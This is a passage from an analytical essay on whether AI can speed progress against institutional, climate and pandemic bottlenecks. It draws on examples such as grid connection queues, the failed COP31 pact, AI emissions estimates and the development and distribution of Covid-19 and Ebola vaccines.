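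Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little productivity from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey is old and came less than two years after the first popular chatbot, so it is weaker evidence than the history of electricity.

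In a November 2025 article written with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, they agreed that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Their argument therefore applies to AI that people have to fit into existing organisations. An AI that could run much of an organisation itself might spread faster than electricity did.

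Such an AI could do much of a water utility's work, including matching payments to accounts, scheduling repairs, ordering chemicals and writing loan applications. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) proposes that governments use AI to reconcile plans from different departments and to monitor whether programmes are being carried out. The report doesn't test this proposal, but Fukuyama himself told Mounk that AI will transform work done in front of computers. A utility short of trained accountants and engineers, as Phnom Penh's was in 1993, could gain a great deal.

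Software that records every meter reading could also make it harder for a clerk to discard a bill in return for a bribe. But Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a bureaucracy without people. In a corrupt utility, the managers who decide whether to buy the software may also share in the bribes. Ek could fire such people because the government supported him, and a director without that support might never be able to put the software into use.

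## Climate change: missing technology, unbuilt infrastructure and free riding

A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions shares the benefit with the whole world, whereas a city that repairs its water pipes keeps most of the benefit. Cutting emissions also requires a great deal of construction and some technologies that do not yet work at full scale, so free riding, unbuilt infrastructure and missing technology all limit progress on climate change.

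Leaders of the technology industry have nonetheless suggested that AI will solve climate change. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that "astounding triumphs" such as "fixing the climate" will "eventually become commonplace", as Capital Brief's *Altman's AI utopia* reports. Altman set no date and did not define "fixing", which could mean only ending emissions, or also reversing the warming they have already caused, which is much harder.

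Soon afterwards an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could satisfy AI's energy demand and still meet its climate goals. Schmidt replied that the world would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it". According to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

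Schmidt's remedy does not obviously fit his diagnosis. If the world is failing for lack of organisation, more intelligence will help only if it makes organising easier or less necessary. The journalist James Temple (2024) made a similar objection to Altman's promise, which he thinks "fundamentally misunderstands the nature of the problem". Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check the bet against the figures, but it isn't evidence that the bet is bad.

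### Technologies that have not reached the market

In 2021 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, mapped out a route to net zero by 2050, the point at which people add no more carbon dioxide to the air than they remove. Axios' *IEA* (2021) reported that existing technology could deliver most of the cuts needed up to 2030, but that almost half of the cuts in 2050 would have to come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The exact share was 46%. By 2023 it had fallen to about 35%, according to the IEA's *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation*.

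Even the 35% figure overstates how much science is missing. The IEA thinks net zero may not require any new scientific concepts, and it describes the improvements it assumes as incremental compared with the discovery of solar cells or batteries. Many of the technologies already exist as prototypes, but engineers still have to build them at full size and find out what breaks and how much they cost. They can learn much of this only by building them.

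The largest gaps are in heavy industry and long-distance transport. Cement kilns turn limestone into lime, and every 100 tonnes of pure limestone releases 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the process, whatever the fuel. A kiln that ran on clean electricity would still emit more than half as much carbon dioxide as it does now, so the company would have to capture the gas or change the recipe. Aircraft are hard to run on batteries because a kilogram of jet fuel holds roughly 40 times as much energy as a kilogram of battery. Steelmakers can use hydrogen instead of coal to remove the oxygen from iron ore, and one plant did so without fossil fuels in 2021. But the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) reports that several pioneering projects, in areas such as clean steel, needed emergency funding or cut jobs in 2025.

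The cost of clean cement is partly a coordination problem. Capturing the carbon could nearly double the price of cement, yet the Swedish researchers Johan Rootzén and Filip Johnsson calculated that this would add only about 1% to the cost of a block of flats. Home buyers would hardly notice, but a cement maker that acted alone would lose customers to cheaper rivals. A better capture process would help, and so would a rule that bound every producer, though only the process requires research.

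New technologies also take a long time to gain customers after they reach the market. *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (IEA, 2026) compares how quickly 640 energy technologies advance at different stages. Of the almost 400 that were not yet on sale, about 40% have moved up at least one stage since 2020, for example from prototype to demonstration. Only 20% of those already on sale in 2020 have advanced further. About 115 technologies are now available but hardly used, and almost 80 of them have been available for more than five years.

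Not all of these 115 products are missed opportunities, since some should fail because something better has overtaken them. But together they form the kind of queue a bottleneck creates, and that queue would grow faster if AI doubled the rate of invention and nothing else changed.

### Cheap power and the wait for a grid

Clean electricity needs much less invention. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that 91% of the large-scale renewable capacity completed in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Solar power cost an average of 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour and onshore wind 3.4 cents.

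Solar panels produce nothing at night, but batteries have become cheap enough to cover much of the gap. In October 2025 the energy think tank Ember estimated that storing a kilowatt-hour in a large new battery costs about 6.5 cents. If a solar farm stores half its output, the average cost of a kilowatt-hour rises by about 3.3 cents, to 7.6 cents. This is competitive with new gas plants in many countries that import gas.

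A developer with land, panels and a buyer still needs a connection to the grid. In early 2026 the IEA counted more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting to be connected worldwide, including power plants, batteries and large consumers such as data centres. The world added a record 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Gap between ambition and progress underscores need for stronger, targeted international collaboration*. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from application to operation, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008.

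Many of the projects in these queues are not serious. American developers often apply in several places to find out where a connection is cheapest. By the end of 2023, they had built only 14% of the capacity they had applied to connect between 2000 and 2018. The speculative applications slow the serious ones. Grid engineers have to simulate how each new plant would affect the lines around it, and when one applicant drops out, they may have to redo the calculations for others.

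AI could do much of this work, where the bottleneck is a shortage of ordinary skilled thought, as in the permit office with three clerks. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, began working with Google on AI tools for it in 2025. But if the calculation shows that a line is full, somebody has to build another. The IEA found that new grid infrastructure often takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete, compared with 1 to 5 years for a wind or solar farm. The SunZia line, built to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to go from proposal to construction.

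Grid operators could also make better use of existing lines. The IEA lists several proven technologies that would make grids more flexible, but regulators' rules, designed to avoid any risk to the power supply, favour older equipment. In many places utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so cheap software that makes a new line unnecessary can reduce their profit. An AI could design that software and draft new rules, but a regulator would have to adopt them.

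Finance is a further limit in poorer countries. A solar farm needs no fuel, so the developer has to raise nearly all of its cost at the start. Suppose a plant costs $700 per kilowatt and each kilowatt produces 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year for 25 years. Repaying the money costs 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour at an interest rate of 5%, and 5.1 cents at 10%. Solar developers in many poorer countries pay about twice the rate paid in rich countries, partly because lenders fear that the local utility will not pay for the power. High interest rates raise the cost of gas power less, because much of a gas plant's cost is fuel bought as the plant runs.

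AI companies compete with energy start-ups for some of the same venture capital. The IEA reports that AI companies received almost 30% of all venture capital in 2025, while investment in energy start-ups fell for the third year in a row, to $27 billion. Higher interest rates and a slump in electric transport explain part of that fall, but some large funds also switched from energy to AI.

### The emissions gap and the failed pact in Antalya

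Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' pledges with the emissions cuts their temperature goals require. The world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. In its best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, which requires emissions to fall by 45% by 2035. Governments' pledges, if all were kept, would cut them by 11–15%.

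UNEP puts the 2035 emissions gap at 16 billion tonnes, according to a summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Current commitments would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

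Countries have the same incentive to free ride as in the ten-country game, but there are many more of them. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and one country suffers 1% of it, that country gains only $2 by avoiding the tonne and will not pay $50 to do so. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each government set its own target and imposes no penalty for missing it or for staying out of the agreement.

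Governments failed to agree on the main political text at COP31, the annual UN climate summit, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung put most of the blame on the EU for threatening to walk out over the wording on fossil fuels, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite finding it weak on money (*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, 2026). In both accounts the argument was about who should give something up and who should pay, and better climate science would not have settled it.

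The summit agreed on 36 other items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But UN climate talks decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a decision, while members of the ozone treaty can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote.

Some of the resistance to cutting emissions is closer to a lack of will than to free riding. A country that depends on oil exports might be worse off even if every country cut emissions together, unless the others compensated it. The United States government does not share the goal of cutting emissions, and the country left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

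Compensation is also far more expensive than it was for the ozone layer. The fund that helps poorer countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals will have about $230 million a year from 2027 to 2029. In 2024 richer countries agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035 for climate action in poorer ones. That is more than a thousand times as much, and many recipients called it far too little.

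In January 2026 the EU introduced a charge on the emissions from making imported steel, cement and some other goods. This is the nearest equivalent to the ozone treaty's trade rules. It gives foreign producers a reason to cut emissions, at least on what they sell to the EU. Chatterjee and Kung list it among the "unilateral trade measures" to which developing countries object. The ozone treaty's restrictions were easier to accept because they came with funding and applied under a treaty that nearly every country helped to write.

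### Two estimates of what AI could cut

*Green and intelligent*, by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues (2025), estimates that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in three sectors that together produce nearly half of the world's emissions. In electricity, AI would help grids use more wind and solar power, cutting about 1.8 billion tonnes. In food, it would help companies design meat and dairy substitutes that taste better and cost less, cutting 0.9 to 3.0 billion. In cars, it would make electric vehicles cheaper and shared trips more common, cutting 0.5 to 0.6 billion.

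To get these figures, the researchers assumed that low-carbon products spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. They drew one curve for the present course and a steeper one for a world with AI, then calculated the difference in emissions. They also assumed how much steeper AI would make the curve. The top of their range is 2.2 billion tonnes above the bottom, and food accounts for 2.1 billion of that. So nearly all of the uncertainty they report is about how many people will stop eating meat and dairy, which depends on taste and habit as well as technology.

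The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) is more cautious, covering only applications that already exist and leaving out any discoveries AI might make. For example, better control of heating and cooling can cut the energy they use in a building by around 10%, and better routes and driving can cut vehicles' energy use by 5–10%. The IEA estimates that if companies and households adopted such tools widely, they would cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035.

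| | Stern and colleagues | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Speeds the spread of clean power, meat and dairy substitutes and cleaner cars | Saves energy in industry, transport and buildings with existing tools |
| Cut in 2035, billion tonnes | 3.2–5.4 | 1.4 |
| Cut as a share of UNEP's 16-billion-tonne gap | 20–34% | 9% |
| Emissions from data centres or AI in 2035, billion tonnes | 0.4–1.6 | About 0.35–0.47 |
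| What the estimate assumes about adoption | AI makes the adoption curves steeper | Companies and households use the tools widely |

The shares of the gap are upper limits, because governments' pledges may already include some of these savings. In both estimates AI saves more than it emits. Data centres now cause about 180 million tonnes of emissions a year, or 0.5% of the total from burning fuel. They are among the few sectors whose emissions the IEA expects to rise up to 2030. That increase is already under way, while the savings are hypothetical.

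The IEA says there is "currently no momentum" towards wide adoption and warns that the total effect could be marginal. It blames poor access to data, missing equipment and skills, regulation and social resistance. People may also offset the savings, for instance by taking a driverless car instead of a train.

Emissions savings from software depend heavily on adoption. Suppose buildings emit 3 billion tonnes a year and a program can cut any building's emissions by 10%. If 20% of owners install it, it saves 60 million tonnes. Improving the program so that it cuts emissions by 12% would raise the savings to 72 million tonnes, while getting 80% of owners to install the original version would raise them to 240 million. In this example, improving the software adds little until many more people use it, and the IEA's figure is based on that wider use.

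AI might also raise adoption by making the software easier to install or configuring it without a specialist. But landlords would still have little reason to buy it where tenants pay the energy bills.

### Solar panels without a treaty

Supporters of AI have a better argument than either estimate. Solar power and batteries have spread because they became cheap, and most buyers were not obeying a treaty. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, according to Ember, equal to more than a third of its grid's capacity. Households, farms and factories bought many of them to escape high electricity prices.

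If AI could make clean cement or aviation fuel cheaper than the ordinary kind, companies would buy it to save money. Even a smaller cost reduction would make it easier for countries to agree. In the ten-country game, when the cost of acting fell from 6 to 2, the penalty needed to make countries act fell from just over 5 to just over 1. Governments that won't risk a trade war to enforce an expensive measure may be willing to enforce a cheap one. New industries also include companies that lobby for climate policy, as DuPont eventually lobbied for limits on CFCs.

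UNEP's 2026 report gives this argument some support. Solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago.

Most of the fall in the price of solar power came long after physicists discovered the underlying effect in the late 1830s. Inventors made the first solar cell in the 1880s, but solar power did not reach 1% of the world's electricity until 2015. Governments, above all in Japan, Germany and China, subsidised panels when they were expensive, and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as they made more.

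As a rule of thumb, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, the price would halve after about three more doublings, when the total reached 8.6 times today's. If AI helped factories learn faster, so that each doubling cut the price by 30%, the total would need to reach only 3.8 times today's. This large gain is plausible because improving a production line involves many small tests and adjustments, but it would still depend on somebody buying the panels.

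Demand also encourages research. Energy storage made up 40% of all energy patents in 2023, after electric cars created a huge market for batteries. The IEA argues that start-ups developing clean fuels or carbon capture cannot survive years without buyers while they wait for a regulation or tax break. Promises to buy these technologies may lead to more invention than better inventors would.

Cheap solar power has not yet brought total emissions down. Electricity demand grew by about 3% in 2025. Renewables and nuclear power supplied nearly 60% of the increase, and other sources, mostly fossil fuels, supplied the rest. Clean supply would have had to grow about 1.7 times as fast to meet all the new demand, and faster still to replace old coal plants. Energy-related carbon dioxide emissions therefore rose slightly, even though renewables set a record that year.

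Electricity also supplies only about a fifth of the energy that people and companies use directly. The rest is mostly fuel for engines, furnaces and boilers. Around 80 countries agreed at Antalya to aim to raise electricity's share worldwide to 35% by 2035, which would let cheap solar power replace more of this fuel. To meet the target, they will need many of the power lines that developers are already waiting for.

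### New materials and fusion

In materials research, AI has been most useful for predicting the results of slow experiments. In 2019 researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute charged and discharged 124 batteries until they wore out, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. They trained a program to predict a battery's lifetime from its first 100 cycles, with an average error of about 9%. The next year the team used such predictions to search 224 ways of charging a battery quickly, and found good ones in 16 days. Testing every method until the batteries wore out would have taken more than 500 days.

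This supports Amodei's view that intelligence can find ways around slow experiments. The short tests worked because the researchers already had complete records of similar batteries. A battery with new chemistry may wear out differently, so researchers have to run the long tests again before trusting the short ones.

The search for new materials has produced more candidates than products. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME program had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which looked stable enough to make. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence that any of the compounds were new, credible and useful all at once. Researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, but other chemists who checked the data concluded that none of them was new.

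A narrower search by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory went better. They used AI and physics calculations to cut 32 million possible battery materials to 18 in about 80 hours. They then made one that could use up to 70% less lithium than existing materials, and powered a light bulb with a battery that contained it. The remaining work, such as improving the material's performance and making it by the tonne, takes place mostly in laboratories and factories.

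Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, also needs both thought and testing. In most designs, magnets hold a gas of charged particles at more than 100 million degrees, and the gas can become unstable within a fraction of a second. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI to control the magnets of an experimental reactor in Lausanne. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI at a reactor in San Diego to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to avoid it.

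Controlling the gas is only one obstacle to fusion power. Fusion start-ups have raised $10 billion since 2020, but the IEA judges that the fuel supply and the materials are not ready for large-scale use. A plant that produced one gigawatt of fusion power for a year would burn about 55 kilograms of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and the world's civilian stock is about half that. Future plants will have to make their own tritium from lithium, and no one has shown that a full-sized system can do it. The reactor walls must also withstand years of bombardment by fast neutrons, and engineers don't have a neutron source powerful enough to test them properly. AI can propose alloys for the walls today, but it can't replace those tests.

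### What it costs to wait

Schmidt's remark could mean either letting AI companies build data centres despite their emissions or relying on AI instead of cutting emissions now. Both are bets, but the first risks much less.

Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates 0.45°C of warming for each 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. If data centres emitted 0.47 billion tonnes a year, the upper IEA figure, for ten years, they would add 4.7 billion tonnes and about 0.002°C. Five more years of global emissions at the current rate would add about 200 billion tonnes and 0.09°C, more than 40 times as much. UNEP's estimate is similar, at around 0.1°C for every five years.

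Suppose the world cut its carbon dioxide emissions from 40 billion tonnes a year to zero in a straight line over 25 years, starting today. It would emit 40 × 25 / 2 = 500 billion tonnes in total. If it started later, it would have to cut emissions much faster to stay within the same total.

| Years of waiting at current emissions | Billion tonnes emitted while waiting | Years left to reach zero | Speed of cuts compared with starting now |
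|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 200 | 15 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 400 | 5 | 5 |
| 12.5 | 500 | 0 | Impossible |

After a five-year wait, AI would have to make the whole transition, including power lines, permits and politics, two-thirds faster, and after ten years, five times as fast. The real budget for staying below 1.5°C is much smaller than 500 billion tonnes. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* puts the budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, little more than three years of current emissions.

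A supporter of the bet could reply that AI might speed up emissions cuts even more. Suppose that in five years it allows the world to cut emissions by 4 billion tonnes each year instead of 1.6 billion. A world that had waited until then would need another ten years to reach zero, while one that had started today would already be down to 32 billion tonnes a year and would need another eight.

| | If AI speeds up the cuts after five years | If it does not |
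|---|---|---|
| Start now | 308 billion tonnes, 0.14°C | 500 billion tonnes, 0.23°C |
| Wait five years | 400 billion tonnes, 0.18°C | 700 billion tonnes, 0.32°C |

Starting now leads to less warming in both columns, so confidence in AI is not by itself a reason to wait. The comparison would change only if early cuts prevented the breakthrough, for example by leaving too little electricity for AI. Replacing a coal plant with cheaper wind power and batteries does not cause such a shortage.

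Waiting would do less harm if AI later made it cheap to remove carbon dioxide from the air. UNEP's best remaining scenario already relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes this century. Reversing 0.1°C of warming would require removing about 200 billion tonnes. That would cost $20 trillion at $100 a tonne, which is far below the current cost of using machines to filter it from the air. Physics also sets a minimum energy requirement of roughly 125 kilowatt-hours per tonne. For 200 billion tonnes, that is 25,000 terawatt-hours, about four-fifths of the electricity the world generates in a year, and present machines need more than ten times the minimum.

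The best argument for delay is financial. If cutting a tonne of emissions costs $300 today and AI may bring that down to $50 within a few years, a government with a limited budget might reasonably spend it first on the many cuts that are already cheap. Meanwhile, it could pay for a few demonstration plants in cement and aviation, so that engineers have something to improve. But some decisions can't wait for better technology. A cement kiln can run for 40 years, and a company that needs a new one next year has to choose from existing designs.

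## Pandemics: vaccines designed in days and delivered over years

A new virus can spread around the world in weeks. In January 2020, scientists designed one of the main Covid-19 vaccines in two days, but Americans then waited eleven months for it, and most people in the poorest countries waited much longer. Many people hope that AI will stop the next pandemic by designing a vaccine almost instantly, but design was a small part of that wait.

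### One vaccine from sequence to syringe

The American company Moderna makes vaccines from mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for building a protein. Its Covid-19 vaccine causes the body's cells to make the spike, the protein that the coronavirus uses to enter them, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) needed only the virus's genetic sequence to begin. Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) lists 2 days for design, 42 for making and testing the first batch, and 21 for regulatory review before the first trial.

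| Date | Event | Days since previous event | Share of time to authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | A Chinese laboratory publishes the sequence | – | – |
| 13 January | Scientists finish the design | 2 | 0.6% |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the first batch to the NIH | 42 | 12.3% |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 21 | 6.1% |
| 27 July | The final trial, of 30,000 people, begins | 133 | 38.9% |
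| 16 November | The trial's first result shows 94.5% efficacy | 112 | 32.7% |
| 18 December | The United States authorises the vaccine | 32 | 9.4% |
| 21 December | Americans outside the trials receive their first doses | 3 | – |
| Late June 2021 | Doses donated by the United States reach Honduras | About 190 | – |

Designing the vaccine took 2 of the 342 days between publication of the sequence and authorisation. If an AI had designed it instantly and every other step had taken as long as it did, the vaccine would have been authorised on 16 December instead of 18 December. More time was lost before design began, because Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had the sequence by 5 January but published it only on the 11th, without official permission.

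After authorisation, most doses went to countries that had paid in advance. The New York Times reported in October 2021 that only about a million doses of Moderna's vaccine had gone to low-income countries, where roughly 700 million people live.

### The decades behind the two days

The design was quick because researchers had already solved the hard parts. In the 1960s, American infants received an experimental vaccine against RSV, a virus that infects the lungs. The vaccine made later infections worse, and two children died. Researchers eventually found part of the reason. The virus's surface protein changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and the vaccine had mostly trained the immune system on the wrong shape.

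In 2013 Jason McLellan, Barney Graham and colleagues worked out how to hold the RSV protein in the right shape. They and others later did the same for the spike protein of the MERS virus, a relative of the Covid-19 virus, by changing two of its amino acids. In January 2020 vaccine designers could make the same two changes to the Covid-19 spike almost at once.

The mRNA itself took just as long to develop. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a small chemical change stops mRNA from provoking a harmful immune reaction, and other researchers spent years improving the fatty particles that carry it into cells. Moderna had already run trials of mRNA vaccines against influenza and other viruses, according to Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded it. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine used the same particles and manufacturing process as several of its other vaccines, so little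 was new except the mRNA sequence.

All of this was a knowledge bottleneck, and researchers needed microscopes, animals and patients as well as good ideas to get past it. They have known HIV's sequence since 1985 but still have no vaccine, partly because the virus mutates so fast. The 0.6% share therefore applies to a virus whose relatives scientists already understood. If the next pandemic comes from a less familiar family, AI could save years of design work. It could save even more time by helping researchers study that family before an outbreak starts.

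### What the trials were waiting for

Human trials took 245 days to produce the first efficacy result, or 72% of the time to authorisation. In the final trial, volunteers received two doses of vaccine or placebo 28 days apart. The researchers then waited for enough of them to catch Covid-19, counting only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose. At the first analysis there were 90 cases in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine had prevented about 94% of cases. The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of safety follow-up after their last dose.

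Amodei writes that the mRNA vaccines "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months" instead of nine. Nine months is roughly the time from the first human dose to authorisation, so on a two-month schedule regulators would have approved Moderna's vaccine in mid-May 2020, when the company had reported virus-blocking antibodies in only eight volunteers.

Early approval would have turned out to be the right decision, but regulators could not have known that. CureVac's mRNA vaccine also produced antibodies in early trials, but it later proved only about 48% effective. The RSV vaccine had shown that a bad vaccine can leave people worse off than no vaccine. Early approval would also have protected few people at first, because Moderna expected to have only about 20 million doses for the United States by the end of 2020.

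A two-month timeline later became possible for updated COVID boosters. On 30 June 2022 the FDA asked manufacturers to update their boosters for the latest Omicron variants, and on 31 August it authorised the new versions, before anyone had human trial results for them. By then hundreds of millions of people had taken the original vaccines, and researchers knew roughly how antibody levels relate to protection. Amodei's target is therefore realistic for a new version of a proven vaccine. To meet it for the first vaccine of its kind, regulators would have to accept much weaker evidence or find another way to get the evidence they need.

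One such way is to infect volunteers deliberately. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and two epidemiologists proposed giving young, healthy people a vaccine or a placebo and then exposing them to the virus. Tens of thousands of people later offered to take part.

A challenge trial, which deliberately exposes volunteers to the virus, needs few people. In a British study that began in March 2021, researchers put the COVID-19 virus into the noses of 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29, and about half became infected. At that rate, 15 people in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a vaccine like Moderna's from a placebo. With 28 days between doses, two weeks for immunity to develop and two weeks of observation, the trial would take 56 days, half the time Moderna's final trial took to give its first result.

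A healthy 25-year-old who caught Covid-19 in 2020 had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Living kidney donors accept a similar or higher risk to help one person, and supporters of infection trials argue that volunteers should be free to take such a risk to help millions. Opponents reply that in 2020 doctors had no reliable treatment and did not know the long-term effects. Results in 25-year-olds might not apply to 80-year-olds, who needed the vaccine most. A trial of 30 people is also too small to detect rare side effects, so regulators would still have wanted the vaccine tested on thousands more.

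The case against infection trials for Covid-19 is mostly practical. The British researchers first had to produce a pure stock of the virus and obtain ethical approval, and by the time they infected anyone, Moderna's vaccine had been in use for over two months. Covid-19 was also so common that an ordinary trial could quickly show whether a vaccine worked. Infection trials are more useful where cases are scarce. In 2016 the FDA approved a cholera vaccine for travellers largely on the evidence of an infection trial. But nobody could ethically run such a trial with a virus as deadly as Ebola.

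### COVAX and the order of the queue

In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, set up COVAX to buy vaccines for every country that joined. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect at least the most vulnerable 20% of each country's people. It delivered its billionth dose in January 2022. When it closed at the end of 2023, two years after its target date, it had delivered nearly two billion.

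By November 2020, before any large trial had reported full results, rich countries with 14% of the world's people had reserved about half of the doses the leading manufacturers expected to make. COVAX raised money more slowly, so its orders came after theirs. It had also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India halted most vaccine exports in spring 2021 to deal with its own epidemic.

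Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. Sam Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick estimated that sharing doses between countries according to need would have saved 1.3 million lives. Both estimates come from models that assume poorer countries could have given people the extra doses quickly.

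Watson and colleagues also estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or about 40,000 a day. If instant design had meant that every Covid-19 vaccine arrived two days earlier, it might have saved around 80,000 people. Fairer sharing of doses would have saved 7 to 16 times as many.

A treaty would have solved only part of this problem. Every country gains when fewer people catch the virus and fewer new variants appear, so each has some reason to let others donate doses. But governments also cared more about their own citizens, and one that gave away doses in early 2021 would have had to explain that to voters still waiting for theirs.

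In 2022 there was at last enough vaccine, but many poorer countries lacked the staff and freezers to deliver it, and people who had already had Covid-19 were less interested in getting it. Moderna's vaccine needed long-term storage at about −20°C. A vaccine that keeps at room temperature would need fewer freezers, so better design can help with delivery even when it saves no time in the laboratory.

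### Tests, refusals and shrinking budgets

The United States also failed to roll out testing quickly, although a test is much simpler than a vaccine. German researchers published a working test for the virus in mid-January 2020, and South Korea approved a commercial one on 4 February. The American kits sent out that week often gave invalid results because one component was faulty, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February. Other countries had succeeded with the same knowledge, so this was an implementation bottleneck. More determined officials might have changed the rules sooner.

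Vaccine refusal was closer to a lack of will. By mid-2021 any American adult could get a free vaccine, yet the health research group KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 of the country's deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. Many who refused worried about how quickly companies had developed the vaccines. Approval after two months would have given them more reason to worry, so some of the time saved in trials might have been spent persuading them.

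Governments lose interest between outbreaks. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) found that in 2024 research funding fell by 18% for Covid-19 and 29% for other priority diseases. The United States, by far the largest funder, then made deep cuts in 2025, including the cancellation of 22 mRNA projects worth up to $500 million. Research on H5N1 bird flu, which has spread through American poultry and dairy cattle, received only about $50 million in 2024.

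### The 100 Days Mission and an Ebola outbreak

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries endorsed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the declaration of a pandemic threat. For Covid-19, the deadline would have been 9 May 2020, close to the date that Amodei's two months implies. In January 2026, the Secretariat that monitors the mission judged that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". In the period it reviewed, only three vaccine candidates for the priority diseases had moved up a trial phase.

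That May, health authorities declared an emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Scientists had known of the virus since 2007, but there was no approved vaccine. Jimenez and Nsofor (2026), in *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years*, argue that this was because nobody had invested in one. Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* describes a plan to change this by funding developers and making the market for the finished vaccine more reliable.

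With more investment, developers could have tested a vaccine's safety and stored doses, and researchers could then have begun an efficacy trial much sooner in 2026. They still could not have shown earlier that the vaccine works, because two previous outbreaks had infected only about 200 people between them.

The response was still fast by past standards. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the first volunteers received experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. The Serum Institute took 14 days to make enough active ingredient for the first trials of Oxford University's vaccine. Lurie and Kelland work for CEPI, which paid for much of this work and was asking for another $128 million, but the dates are easy to check.

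On day 100 there was still no approved vaccine. The Oxford vaccine entered an efficacy trial on 30 November (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026), about seven months after the first reported cases. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine reached the same stage six and a half months after the virus's sequence appeared. By the end of November the outbreak had caused more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, with about 30 people dying each day since mid-September.

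The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses, so manufacturing is not delaying the vaccine this time. For the trial, health workers first have to find people who have been near a confirmed patient, then vaccinate them. In August Lurie and Kelland wrote that contact tracing and case reporting were far too weak to support a vaccination campaign.

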